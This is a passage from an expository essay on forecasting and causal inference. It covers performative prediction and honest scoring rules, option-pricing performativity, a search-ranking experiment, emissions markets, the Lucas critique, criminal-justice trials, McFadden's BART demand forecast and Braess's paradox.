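This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the policy. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome forecast-invariant if the forecast makes no further difference to it once people's response is known. They prove that, for a forecaster who knows only the causal graph, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. In the graph, the response has to block every route from the forecast to the outcome. If frightened citizens also stay at home after reading the forecast, whatever the government decides, policy no longer blocks every route. The forecaster would then also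 have to condition on the citizens' behaviour.

Conditional forecasts remove the uncertainty about which known response people will choose, but a forecaster can only condition on responses that somebody has thought of. If the forecast of an outbreak spurred a company to develop a new vaccine, the outcome would depend on a response that none of the conditional forecasts covered.

Predictions that change the system they describe can also give forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose distancing would reduce the chance of an outbreak from 90 per cent to 30 per cent, and the forecaster receives a penalty equal to the squared error. Honest forecasts lead to distancing and an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster instead claims that the chance is 95 per cent with distancing and 90 per cent without, policymakers choose not to distance, and the expected penalty is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.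 Nobody discovers the lie because they never see what would have happened with distancing.

Penalties of this kind reward honesty when forecasts have no influence. Boeken and colleagues prove that they generally fail for performative forecasts, even if the outcome is forecast-invariant, and propose two alternatives. One ties the forecaster's pay partly to how well the decision turns out for the decision-makers. The other uses an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probability it brought about. The expected squared error is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where f is the forecast and p is the true probability. The second term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the lying forecaster reduces it by steering policymakers towards a near-certain outbreak. A forecaster paid only for making the first term small has no incentive to steer, but in this example would not be penalised for lying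 either.

### Option prices

The best-known historical case of a theory changing what it describes comes from finance. An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price by a fixed date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a theory of how much an option should cost. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied the history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which also opened in 1973. They conclude that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for arbitrage, not because it described a pattern that prices already followed.

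Arbitrage can pull option prices towards the values a formula gives. If an option sells for $6 and the formula gives $5, a trader can sell the option and then buy and sell the underlying shares in a way that should reproduce its payoff for about $5. The trader keeps about $1. As more people do the same, their sales push the option's price down towards $5. The formula also assumes that trading is free, so it became more accurate as trading became cheaper.

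*An engine, not a camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) distinguishes several kinds of performativity, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) summarises. Performativity is generic if people use a model, effective if using it changes what they do, and Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if using it makes the world more like the model. Option pricing was Barnesian, whereas the navigation app's prediction was effective but made the world less like what it predicted.

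The history of one exchange cannot show how much of the improved fit was due to the theory. There was no similar exchange where traders did not use the formula, and trading might have become cheaper anyway. But arbitrage is well understood, and it would not have pushed prices towards the formula's values if traders had not known the formula. MacKenzie and Millo also stress that performativity has limits. On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth. Since then, investors have paid more for options that protect against another crash than the formula implies, even though traders know the formula.

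### Search results

Randomised experiments can measure a predictor's influence more directly. In *Performative Power* (2022), Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's outcomes that it could cause by changing its algorithm. In their simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms offering perfectly interchangeable services have none.

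Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, which borrows the title of MacKenzie's book, measured this power for online search. They started from the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They wrote a browser extension that randomly either changed each page of results before the user saw it or left it alone. Some changes swapped two ordinary results, and others hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Each change took about 40 milliseconds, and in a trial run users did not seem to notice.

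From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers analysed 45,625, almost all on Google. The first result normally received 43 per cent of clicks, but only 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, so by this measure Google's performative power is at least 0.27.

Clicks on the first result fell more when it was moved down and advertisements and shopping boxes were added to the page than with either change alone. On searches where a shopping box normally appears, both changes together reduced clicks by 66 per cent. These searches made up only 3.2 per cent of the data, so this figure is less certain than the others.

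In every arrangement, the top result received the most clicks. If a search engine ranked pages by clicks, adopting almost any of these rankings would therefore produce clicks that supported it, which is why the researchers describe them all as close to performatively stable. Position did not account for all of the clicks, however, since Google's own first choice received more clicks at the top than other results did there.

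The experiment was randomised and found large differences, which is strong evidence that position affects clicks. The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, so they may not be typical, although the Commission had reported a similar-sized effect in Britain for a fall of two places. The result also depends on the assumption that rearranging one page does not affect how people behave in later searches, which is plausible for small, occasional changes but not for large or permanent ones. The Commission's investigation included an experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week because the search results had become noticeably worse. If Google changed its ranking permanently, users might learn to scroll further down, and websites might redesign their pages. The randomised experiment measured how strongly position already affects clicks and was not designed to predict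 these responses.

### What forecasters know about the distribution map

Kehrenberg and colleagues classify problems in performative prediction by how much the forecaster knows about the distribution map. A forecaster who can simulate people's responses can test any number of predictors before publishing one. Otherwise, the forecaster has to publish predictors and observe what happens. This is often enough to find a stable predictor, because the forecaster can check whether a predictor is stable using only the data it brings about. Finding the optimal predictor is usually much harder, because it depends on how people would respond to every unpublished predictor.

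Assuming a shape for the map, such as the straight line in the festival example, reduces the number of predictors the forecaster has to try. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 result by Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic, who found that this can be worthwhile even if the assumed shape is wrong. More data will never remove the error from the wrong shape, but the remaining error shrinks much faster than it would without any assumption. If data are scarce and the shape is roughly right, the total error is smaller with the assumption than without it.

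Much of this work is mathematical, and organisations that use predictors have had little practical guidance. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and propose that organisations rate each predictor by how strongly it influences outcomes and how serious the consequences could be. These ratings determine how much algorithmic correction or human oversight the predictor needs.

De Unánue and Sobrino, who draw on 15 years of applied work in government and public policy, object to the search for equilibrium itself. They argue that a predictor and the institution using it keep changing each other, so an organisation should monitor its predictor continuously and check whether it outperforms the practice it replaced. How far they are right depends on how quickly the map changes. If the festival's visitors respond in the same way every year, retraining removes about 97 per cent of the initial error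 within five years, so the equilibrium is a sensible target. If their habits change every two or three years, the town will never get close to equilibrium and would do better to check whether each forecast improved on the organisers' earlier guesswork.

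## New institutions and changes of policy regime

Founding an institution changes the rules people live under, and often lets them do things that were impossible before. A published forecast, by contrast, can change what people do even if those rules stay the same.

The philosopher John Searle distinguished two kinds of rule in *Speech Acts* (1969). Regulative rules govern behaviour that would exist without them. For example, people would drive even if no rule told them which side of the road to use. Constitutive rules make new behaviour possible. Without the rules of chess, two people could push pieces around a board, but neither could checkmate the other. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle gave constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper counts as a ten-pound note in Britain because people there collectively accept that it does.

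A constitutive rule usually creates a mechanism. Without the rules of chess, for example, a model of people moving pieces of wood has no variable for who won. Regulative rules can create mechanisms too. People drove fast before there were speeding fines, but the fines made a driver's savings depend on their speed for the first time.

### An emissions market

The European Union's market in carbon dioxide, which opened in 2005, uses both kinds of rule. Power stations and factories were already emitting the gas, and the market limits how much they emit in total. It also has a constitutive rule, under which an entry in an electronic register counts as an allowance to emit one tonne. A model of European industry in 2004 would have needed several new variables to describe 2005:

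- the total number of allowances that governments issue
- the number in each firm's account
- the price of an allowance
- the number each firm hands in to cover its emissions for the year
- the fine for each missing allowance, initially €40

Criminals soon used the EU's market in emission allowances in a way its designers had not intended. They collected value-added tax on allowances they sold and disappeared with the money. Europol estimated in 2009 that this fraud had cost governments about €5 billion.

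The new variables also link old ones. Suppose two firms, A and B, each emit 100 tonnes, and each further tonne is more expensive to cut. If A cuts a tonnes, the last one costs it €a, and if B cuts b tonnes, the last one costs it €3b. Without a market, neither firm cuts anything. The government then issues 160 allowances, so the firms must cut 40 tonnes between them. Each firm cuts until its last tonne costs as much as an allowance. If an allowance costs €p, then a = p and b = p/3. The cuts add up to 40 when p = 30, so A cuts 30 tonnes and B cuts 10.

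Now suppose A finds a way to halve its costs. It cuts 2p tonnes instead of p, so the price that makes the cuts add up to 40 falls to about €17. B responds to the lower price by cutting only 5.7 tonnes. B's emissions now depend on A's technology, even if the two firms have never had any contact.

If the country already had a carbon tax, setting it at €30 a tonne would at first have produced the same cuts as the market, 30 tonnes by A and 10 by B. But after A's discovery, A would cut 60 tonnes under the tax and B would still cut 10. The tax matches the market before the discovery but not after it, like the fixed substitute for a new link in a network.

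### Institutions as equilibria

Many economists and some philosophers see institutions as patterns of behaviour that were possible all along. The philosopher David Lewis developed an influential account of this kind in *Convention* (1969). On this view, people drive on the left in Britain because everyone else does. This pattern is an equilibrium because no driver would gain by switching alone, and everyone driving on the right would be an equilibrium too.

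Money can be explained in the same way. Suppose a trader can accept a metal token in exchange for goods worth 2 to them, and can later spend it on goods worth 3 if the next trader accepts it. If a proportion q of traders accept tokens, accepting one is worthwhile when 3q > 2, which means q must be above two thirds. In one equilibrium nobody accepts tokens, and in another everybody does. If a ruler persuades 70 per cent of traders to accept them, the others will have a reason to follow, and the token will become a currency.

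In a model that includes q, founding the currency is an ordinary intervention that raises q from 0 to 0.7. It creates a mechanism only relative to a model of barter that leaves out q. The equilibrium view therefore resembles the physicist's view that a new device merely rearranges existing matter, and it is similarly weak as a method of prediction. Shells, cigarettes and entries in a register could all circulate as money, and the model does not determine which will, if any.

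Searle's view has the advantage of explaining why people talk about money and allowances as if they had powers of their own. In 2015 the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala proposed combining the two accounts, arguing that constitutive rules are regulative rules plus a new name. "This entry counts as an allowance" and "the holder of an allowance may emit one tonne" together imply that the holder of the entry may emit one tonne. This implied rule doesn't mention allowances, and people follow it because doing so is in their interest, given what others do.

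Which account is right matters little to whether founding an institution creates a mechanism. B's emissions depend on A's technology only after the market opens, whether or not the word "allowance" could be eliminated.

However, the equilibrium view makes it harder to say what an institution causes. If an institution is a pattern of behaviour, nobody can change the institution first and then see how the behaviour responds. Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, raises this problem for the idea that social structures explain what people do in the way a whole explains its parts. She instead treats structures as constraints that interact with people's choices. In an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, Jason takes the first bus to a factory job that starts at 6 am. The city cancels the route, he has no other way to get there on time, and he loses the job. Jason's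 choice to go to work affects his attendance only while the bus is running. The route therefore acts like a switch variable for the effect of his choice, and the city can change it without first changing what he wants.

### Which policies a relation can survive

Economists have mostly studied changes to the rule a government uses to set an existing policy, which are less dramatic than founding an institution. They call such a rule a policy regime. A central bank, for instance, might start to tolerate higher inflation. The main question is which relations in an economist's model will still hold under the new regime.

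Leonid Hurwicz gave a precise form to Haavelmo's idea that autonomy is relative. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) describes Hurwicz's 1962 paper as the clearest statement of the original meaning of "structural". A relation is structural with respect to a class of policies if it stays the same under all of them. Economists can then use it to forecast the effects of any policy in that class. A model that specifies less about how the economy works is generally structural for a smaller class of policies.

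Jacob Marschak asked in 1953 how much structure an economist needs to know to answer a given question. The answer is often much less than a full model. Suppose buyers want 90 − 2(p + t) units of a good and sellers offer p units, where p is the price sellers receive and t is a tax per unit. Sales are 30 without the tax and fall by two thirds of a unit for each unit of tax. If the tax has varied in the past, an economist can read the figure of two thirds directly from the records and use it to forecast the effect of another change, without knowing how buyers and sellers each respond to prices.

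To predict sales under a price ceiling of 20, the economist needs to know separately how sellers respond to price. In this market, sellers would offer 20 units under the ceiling. The tax records fit equally well with another market, in which buyers want 60 − (p + t) units and sellers offer 2p − 30. There too, sales are 30 without the tax and fall by two thirds of a unit for each unit of tax, but sellers would offer only 10 units under the ceiling. Heckman gives the name Marschak's Maxim to the general advice to estimate only what the question requires.

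The effects of a new tax are harder to forecast than those of a change in an existing one, because there are no records of them. Economists can still predict them if they know from other price changes how buyers and sellers each respond, and if buyers treat the tax like any other price increase. In their classification of policy questions, Heckman and Pinto treat forecasting the effects of untried policies as a separate problem, and it relies heavily on assumptions of this kind.

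### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the relations in the economic models of his day would not hold after a change of policy regime. People decide how much to save, produce or charge partly according to what they expect the government to do. If the government adopts a different rule and people come to understand it, they will change their own decision rules, and forecasts based on the old ones will be wrong.

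Suppose the output gap, the percentage by which a country's output exceeds its normal level, is

output gap = 2 × (inflation − expected inflation)

When inflation is higher than people expected, firms produce more, perhaps because they mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products. For many years people have expected inflation of 2 per cent. An economist who looks only at inflation and output will then find that the output gap equals 2 × inflation − 4, a formula that fits the records perfectly.

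According to the formula, raising inflation to 6 per cent would produce an output gap of 8 per cent. This is correct at first if nobody anticipates the change. But once people expect 6 per cent, the gap is 2 × (6 − 6) = 0, and the country has higher inflation with no extra output. If expectations move halfway towards actual inflation each year, the gap is 8 per cent in the first year, then 4, 2 and 1 per cent in the next three. In Hurwicz's terms, the economist's formula is structural only for policies that leave expected inflation at 2 per cent.

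This is mainly a case of an omitted variable, not a new mechanism. Expected inflation already affected output before the government changed its policy. The economist could not have detected this effect in the records because expected inflation had never varied. Similarly, if people were always disposed to learn from a run of high inflation, the influence of past inflation on expectations existed before the new policy activated it.

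A change of policy regime can also create a causal mechanism. When New Zealand gave its central bank a published inflation target in 1990, people's expectations could depend on the target for the first time. Records of how people had responded to past inflation could not show how much they would trust the target.

Some difficulties remain even when the model includes expectations. Lucas imagined governments choosing a new regime once and for all. Several economists objected that this assumes the public believes policy will never change, although it has just changed. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) quotes the remedy of Thomas Cooley and colleagues, who proposed treating anything that changes unpredictably as a sequence of random variables. In effect, the regime becomes a switch variable that the public knows about and assigns probabilities to.

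The public may even anticipate the economists' advice. Chemla and Hennessy's *Equilibrium Counterfactuals* considers economists who estimate a model and then use it to guide policy. People in the real economy foresee that policy may change as a result, but the people in the model do not, so the estimates are biased and can even have the wrong sign. Chemla and Hennessy show that, under a suitable condition, the economists can eliminate the bias by repeatedly revising the expectations in the model until they match the policy advice, much as the town did with its festival forecasts.

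### Changes too small to alter beliefs

Leeper and Zha ask when an economist can safely ignore the critique. In their theoretical model, the money supply alternates between a low-growth regime that lasts 30 years on average and a high-growth regime that lasts 10. The public knows how both regimes work but cannot see which is in force, so it uses Bayes' theorem to work out the probability of each from the growth it observes.

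A change in the money supply has two kinds of effect. The direct effects are those it would have if everyone remained certain that the policy regime had not changed. The expectations-formation effects are the rest, which arise because people revise their beliefs about the regime. A standard linear model forecasts only the direct effects, so it will be accurate if the expectations-formation effects are small.

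To judge whether a proposed policy is likely to make people think the regime has changed, Leeper and Zha divide the policy's direct effect by the usual standard deviation of such effects. If the absolute value of the result is well below 2, the policy falls within the normal variation of the current regime, so people have little reason to think the regime has changed. Leeper and Zha call such an intervention "modest".

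They find that a small but persistent intervention is more likely to make the linear model fail than a large but brief one. A simplified example shows why. Suppose monthly money growth has a mean of 0 in the low regime and 1 in the high regime, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The public initially thinks the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of the low regime.

| | One month at 3, then eleven at 0 | Twelve months at 1 |
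|---|---|---|
| Total growth over the year | 3 | 12 |
| Total divided by its usual standard deviation (√12) | 0.87 | 3.46 |
| Odds after the intervention | 8 to 1 for the low regime after the first month | 4 to 1 for the high regime after the year |

Growth of 3 in a single month favours the high regime by a factor of about 12. This is too little to overcome the public's initial confidence, and five ordinary months fully restore that confidence. A month of growth at 1 favours the high regime by a factor of only 1.65, but twelve such months in a row favour it by a factor of about 400.

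Leeper and Zha also fitted a statistical model to postwar American data and used it to examine policies that Federal Reserve officials might consider. Many were modest but still changed the economic forecasts enough to matter to a policymaker. For others, the statistic was high enough to cast doubt on the forecasts. Harrison (2014) recommends the same test for simulations of forward guidance, in which a central bank announces its likely future interest rates.

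A high value is a warning, not proof that the forecast is wrong, because if the two regimes are nearly the same, it makes little difference which one people believe is in force. A low value is reassuring only if the public learns about the regime from the size of policy changes. A government could make its central bank independent without changing the money supply or interest rates that month. The direct effect, and so the statistic, would be zero, but people might immediately expect lower inflation. In Leeper and Zha's model, the public knows both possible regimes from the start, whereas a new kind of institution adds a regime that people may never have considered.

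### Whether the critique matters in practice

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) looked for evidence of the problem Lucas described. They compiled a database of all articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited his 1976 paper, and recorded how each article used the paper and what evidence it gave. They found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique, and numerous studies that refuted it for particular economic relations.

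The refutations use tests of super exogeneity. In the inflation example, econometricians would look for a period in which inflation clearly began to behave differently and check whether the formula relating inflation to output changed too. If the formula stayed the same, the critique would be wrong about that relation and that change. Ericsson and Irons illustrate the method with the demand for money in the United Kingdom.

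Later work also found less instability than the Lucas critique would suggest. Lubik and Surico report that in many studies, past policy changes seemed to have no significant effect on the stability of models that use only past data and omit expectations. If Lucas is right, models that include expectations should be more stable, but Estrella and Fuhrer found that some may be less stable than simpler models that also fit the data better.

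These findings count against assuming that every change of policy will invalidate a model, but they do not show that the critique is wrong in general. A test can miss a real change, especially if few years of data are available after it or if the size of economic shocks changed at the same time. Lubik and Surico dispute the conclusion that the critique is unimportant in practice. Many historical changes of policy may also have been modest in Leeper and Zha's sense, in which case the old relations should have survived even if Lucas was right. Haavelmo's warning that a relation can persist without being autonomous also applies to these findings.

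Lucas's followers hoped to solve the problem by estimating deeper parameters, such as people's preferences and firms' technology, that no policy would alter. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, judged the record of this approach mixed at best, because the data had yielded few stable parameters. In 2010 he was more optimistic about some applications. Robert LaLonde had shown in 1986 that standard methods applied to non-experimental data could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. But when Heckman and Joseph Hotz first rejected the models that did not fit data from before the programme, the remaining models closely matched the experiment. This is encouraging for forecasts about training schemes, which resemble many earlier schemes, but it is weaker evidence about institutions with no close precedent.

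### What trials of limited programmes can show

Randomised trials avoid many of the assumptions in economic models. But a trial needs an intervention that researchers can give to one group and withhold from another, and some critics think this requirement has political consequences.

In 2016 the epidemiologist Sharon Schwartz and colleagues argued that insisting on well-defined interventions favours policies that leave the existing social system intact. Researchers can randomly give some people money, for example, but they cannot randomly give them a different social class, which combines wealth, education, occupation and much else. If only well-defined interventions count as causes, research will concentrate on small changes within the current system.

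The strength of this argument depends on what "well-defined" means. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well-defined if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. This does not logically exclude large reforms, but researchers may still avoid them in practice. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), replying to their critics, accept that the standard approach in epidemiology does not require interventions to be humanly feasible. But they point out that much of its theory and teaching uses only feasible examples, and that the approach leaves the notion of an intervention unclear. Robinson and Bailey (2020), in *What Social Epidemiology Brings to the Table*, argue that quantitative research on causes has still not dealt adequately with the problems that matter most to those who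 study the social causes of disease.

If small changes within the system had large and lasting effects, this bias would matter less. Stevenson, in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), argues that in criminal justice they rarely do. She starts from a survey of 122 randomised trials, conducted over about 50 years with at least 100 participants each, of programmes such as counselling, job training, intensive probation and boot camps. Only 29 of the trials (24 per cent) found a statistically significant benefit, and 77 (63 per cent) had an estimated effect in the desired direction.

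The most natural reading of these figures is that some programmes helped and most did little. If none had any effect, chance alone would produce a significant benefit in about 3 of 122 trials, not 29, although researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. Stevenson notes that many of the trials may have been too small to detect a real effect reliably. But if all the programmes had worked, about 49 trials would have found a significant benefit even if each had only a 40 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

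Her evidence from repeated trials is stronger. An experiment in Minneapolis found that arresting people accused of domestic violence led to fewer repeat incidents than giving them advice or ordering them to leave, and many places then made arrest mandatory. Only one of six later trials found a significant benefit. In Hawaii, the HOPE programme punished each probation violation, such as a failed drug test, with a short, immediate jail stay. The first trial found large reductions in drug use and time in jail, and at least 160 places adopted the approach. Trials at five other sites found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation. Summer jobs for teenagers are one of the few programmes that have also succeeded in repeat trials.

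Stevenson describes the social world as full of "stabilizers", forces that return people to the course they were already on. A job-training programme may get someone a temporary job, but when it ends they face the same employers, housing and discrimination as before. She compares such a person to an orange that is pushed up the side of a bowl and rolls back down when released.

Critics dispute how bleak the evidence is. *The Precautionary Principle*, a reply in the policy magazine Vital City, points out that the combined analysis of five of the arrest trials found 25 per cent less new victimisation on average after an arrest, although the effect on repeat offending was not statistically significant. It also argues that trials of policing in high-crime areas were a weak test of what more policing could do, because they typically added only 15 to 20 minutes of police presence per shift. Another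 Vital City reply, *Causal Research*, recommends running trials faster and in more settings to learn why successes fail to repeat. These are reasonable objections to the claim that limited programmes cannot work, but they concern limited programmes rather than changes of institution or policy regime.

Neither side's evidence settles what a new institution would do. The trials compare people who live under the same laws and institutions and differ only in whether they received the programme, so they contain no data on what happens when those institutions change. If stabilising forces come from institutions, changing the institutions might weaken those forces, which in Stevenson's comparison would change the shape of the bowl. It might also make matters worse, as the cobra bounty did. Stevenson explicitly makes no claim about reform on this scale, and says that people who attempt it are "flying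 half-blind".

Some of the 122 trials involved new institutions, such as drug courts, which offer defendants supervised treatment. But a trial can only compare defendants sent to a drug court with those sent elsewhere. It does not measure how opening the court changes the behaviour of police and prosecutors, who might bring more drug cases once treatment is available. Those changes would affect both groups, so they would not appear in the difference between them.

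Expanding a programme can change the conditions that produced its original results. In a large housing experiment, children under 13 whose families received help moving to less poor neighbourhoods later earned more and were more likely to attend college. Too few families moved to change the neighbourhoods much. A government that moved enough families to change the makeup of these neighbourhoods could also change rents, schools and the behaviour of existing residents, so the original result might no longer apply.

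*The Precautionary Principle* objects that the case for systemic reform is unscientific because no evidence could count against it, and that those who propose a potentially harmful policy should first have to show that it is safe. The objection is fair if reformers treat the failure of small programmes as evidence for large ones. But some large changes can be tested. The paper itself cites good evidence that restrictions on young drivers reduce crime in the United States and Canada, although nobody could assign such laws in an ordinary trial. Researchers can compare states or provinces that adopt different laws at different times, but no such comparison is possible before an institution has been adopted somewhere.

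## Forecasting the effects of things that have never been built

Sometimes a forecaster has to predict what an institution, a railway or a device will do before one exists anywhere. Heckman and Pinto distinguish this problem from three others that economists face. New York's congestion charge, a fee for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan, can illustrate all four:

1. **Evaluating an existing policy.** The charge began in January 2025. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) compares travel since then with a statistical forecast of what would have happened without the charge, and estimates that subway and bus use each rose by about 6 per cent.
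2. **Explaining how a policy works.** For example, drivers might have switched to public transport or given up their trips. The same paper finds that switching was more important.
3. **Forecasting an existing policy's effects elsewhere.** Officials in Chicago might ask what a similar charge would do there.
4. **Forecasting the effects of an untried policy.** Singapore's planners faced this problem in 1975, when no other city had a congestion charge.

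An action can create a mechanism even when similar actions have been taken before. A new factory makes a town's air depend on what the factory burns, but thousands of towns already have factories, and a forecaster can learn from them. The hard part is then judging how this town differs from the others.

When a programme has never been tried, forecasters cannot compare participants with non-participants unless somebody first runs a demonstration. According to Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Policy Analysis*, they need a structural model with ingredients that nobody has experienced before. Heckman and Pinto quote the economist Frank Knight, who said in effect in 1921 that we need forecasts because the future differs from the past, but can make them only because it also resembles the past.

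### Predicting choices from attributes

Forecasters can use the resemblance by describing the new thing in terms of attributes that existing things also have. For a commuter, the attributes of a new railway include the fare, the walking time and the time on board. The forecaster uses data on existing transport to estimate how each attribute affects people's choices, takes the railway's attributes from the plans, and assumes that the effects will be the same for the railway.

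The economist Daniel McFadden tested this method in the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s, while engineers were completing Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway. The standard tool was the gravity model, which divides a city into zones. It predicts more trips between two zones if they have more people or jobs, and fewer if the journey takes longer. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that such models were very hard to use to predict the effect of an entirely new railway.

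McFadden modelled individual commuters instead. Each way of getting to work, i, has a score Vᵢ, which is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a coefficient. A random term represents tastes and circumstances that the data do not record, and each commuter picks the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and all follow a certain distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of choosing option i is

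P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)]

Kenneth Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977) describes a version of the multinomial logit model that he fitted to 771 workers surveyed before BART was available. Each extra minute on a bus lowered the bus's score by 0.0259, and each extra minute of walking lowered it by 0.0689. A minute of walking therefore lowered the score as much as about 2.7 minutes on the bus.

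Adding an option to the model only requires adding a term to the formula's denominator. Suppose a commuter drives with probability 0.75 and takes the bus with probability 0.25, and a new railway is identical to the bus except that it saves 20 minutes on board over the return journey. The railway's score is 20 × 0.0259 = 0.518 higher than the bus's, so the commuter is exp(0.518) = 1.68 times as likely to choose it as the bus. The odds of car, bus and railway are 3 : 1 : 1.68, which gives probabilities of about 0.53, 0.18 and 0.30.

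A railway differs from a bus in more than speed. The model also has a constant for each option, which captures the average effect of everything the data leave out, such as comfort or the risk of crime. Nobody could estimate a constant for BART before it opened, because there were no data on people choosing it. Train therefore borrowed the constants from the buses. He gave people who would drive to a BART station the constant for driving to a bus stop, and people who would walk or take a bus to the station the constant for walking to a bus stop.

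### How accurate the BART forecast was

McFadden's team interviewed commuters before BART was running and again in 1975. He reports these shares of journeys to work:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted (%) | Actual (%) | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8 | 59.9 | −4.1 |
| Carpool | 22.9 | 21.7 | +1.2 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 | +2.7 |
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 | +0.1 |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's forecast was far more accurate, and Heckman and Pinto cite his Nobel Prize-winning work as an example of how to forecast demand for something new.

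But the success was narrower than the table suggests. Every figure in it matches a calculation that Train made after removing everyone who walked to a BART station and deleting that option from the model. With the walkers included, the model predicted that BART would carry 12.3 per cent of trips, which was nearly twice the actual share of 6.8 per cent and closer to the official forecast. Almost all of the error came from the walkers. The model predicted that 7.5 per cent of commuters would walk to BART, but only 0.6 per cent (four people in the sample) did.

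Train had a legitimate reason for removing them, since he wanted to know how well the model predicted everything else. It did so well, predicting, for example, that 5.3 per cent of the remaining commuters would drive to a BART station, when 5.2 per cent did. But nobody could have known before BART opened which option to remove, so the close match for BART is not evidence that the method could have forecast its total share.

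One explanation for the error is that the model left out something people cared about. When Train fitted a new model to data from after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one he had borrowed from the bus. He checked whether people valued time on board, waiting, changing or walking differently for BART than for buses. They might have disliked the walk more, for example, because many stations stood among unpleasant car parks. He found no significant differences, so whatever put people off was not among the attributes he had measured.

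Some of the data were also wrong. Train's team derived the walking times for 1975 from a simulation of the network that planners expected in 1980, which had many more bus lines. They removed the extra lines but did not lengthen the walks. The average walk to a bus in the earlier sample was 1.78 times as long as in the later one, although bus services had hardly changed. The understated walking times probably made the model predict too many bus passengers. They explain less of the error for BART, because planners knew fairly accurately where the stations would be.

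McFadden admits his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and how many would still take the bus once BART was running. He says forecasters have since learned to ask people in detail what they would choose in hypothetical situations. This can reveal reactions to a product that does not exist yet, although people may not do what they say.

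### Red buses and blue buses

Another possible explanation is the logit formula itself. The ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available, because the formula's denominator cancels. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It makes adding an option easy, but it can give absurd results.

Bierlaire works through the standard example in *Nested logit models*. A car and a red bus take equally long, so the model gives each a probability of one half. The bus company then introduces blue buses that are identical except for their colour. All three options have the same score, so the model gives each one third. It therefore predicts that adding blue buses will make a third of drivers switch to the bus. If commuters do not care about colour, half will still drive, and a quarter will take each kind of bus.

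Reverse Bayesianism leads to a similar mistake about the tram, because both rules keep the ratio between old options fixed when a new one appears. In the bus example, the ratio of car to red bus should instead change from 1:1 to 2:1.

A two-step model avoids this absurdity. Train tried two such models, in which commuters first choose between driving alone, carpooling and public transport, and then choose a type of public transport. In one of them, public transport as a whole is exactly as attractive as its best option, so introducing blue buses correctly leaves the share of drivers at one half.

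These models did little to improve the BART forecast. The ordinary logit model overestimated total use of public transport by 37 per cent, and the two-step models by 35 and 22 per cent. Train concluded that the logit assumption was not the main problem, though it may have contributed.

A two-step model also requires the forecaster to decide in advance which options are similar. This is easy when the options differ only in color, but it is harder to predict whether commuters will see a fast electric railway as a kind of bus, a substitute for the car or something else. The forecaster cannot determine this from data on cars and buses alone.

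### A new road between known roads

New links are easier to forecast when the forecaster understands all the parts. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's journey longer, even if no more people drive. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city centre each morning, through either town A or town B:

- The roads from the suburb to A and from B to the centre are narrow. Each takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it.
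- The roads from A to the centre and from the suburb to B are wide. Each always takes 45 minutes.

Drivers split evenly between the routes, because if one were busier, it would be slower and some would switch. Each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The city then opens a road from A to B so short that driving it takes almost no time. A narrow road takes at most 4,000/100 = 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes on a wide one. Every driver therefore takes the narrow road to A, the new road to B and the narrow road to the centre. The journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can save time by going back to an old route, which would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

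Nobody has set an existing variable or changed the rule for any of the old roads. Reassigning drivers between the two old routes could not reproduce the result either, because each route includes only one narrow road. The narrow roads used to carry 4,000 drivers between them, and now they carry 8,000.

Yet a planner could calculate the 80 minutes before construction began, using only the rules for the old roads, the length of the new one and the assumption that drivers take the fastest route. All of these are available in advance, unlike the constant for walking to BART.

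The answer is still sensitive to the inputs. With 2,000 drivers, the same new road would cut the journey from 55 minutes to 40. The road shortens journeys if there are fewer than 3,000 drivers and lengthens them if there are more (up to a point). A planner who understood every road perfectly but expected half the actual traffic would therefore recommend a road that lengthened everyone's journey.

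### Grants for school attendance

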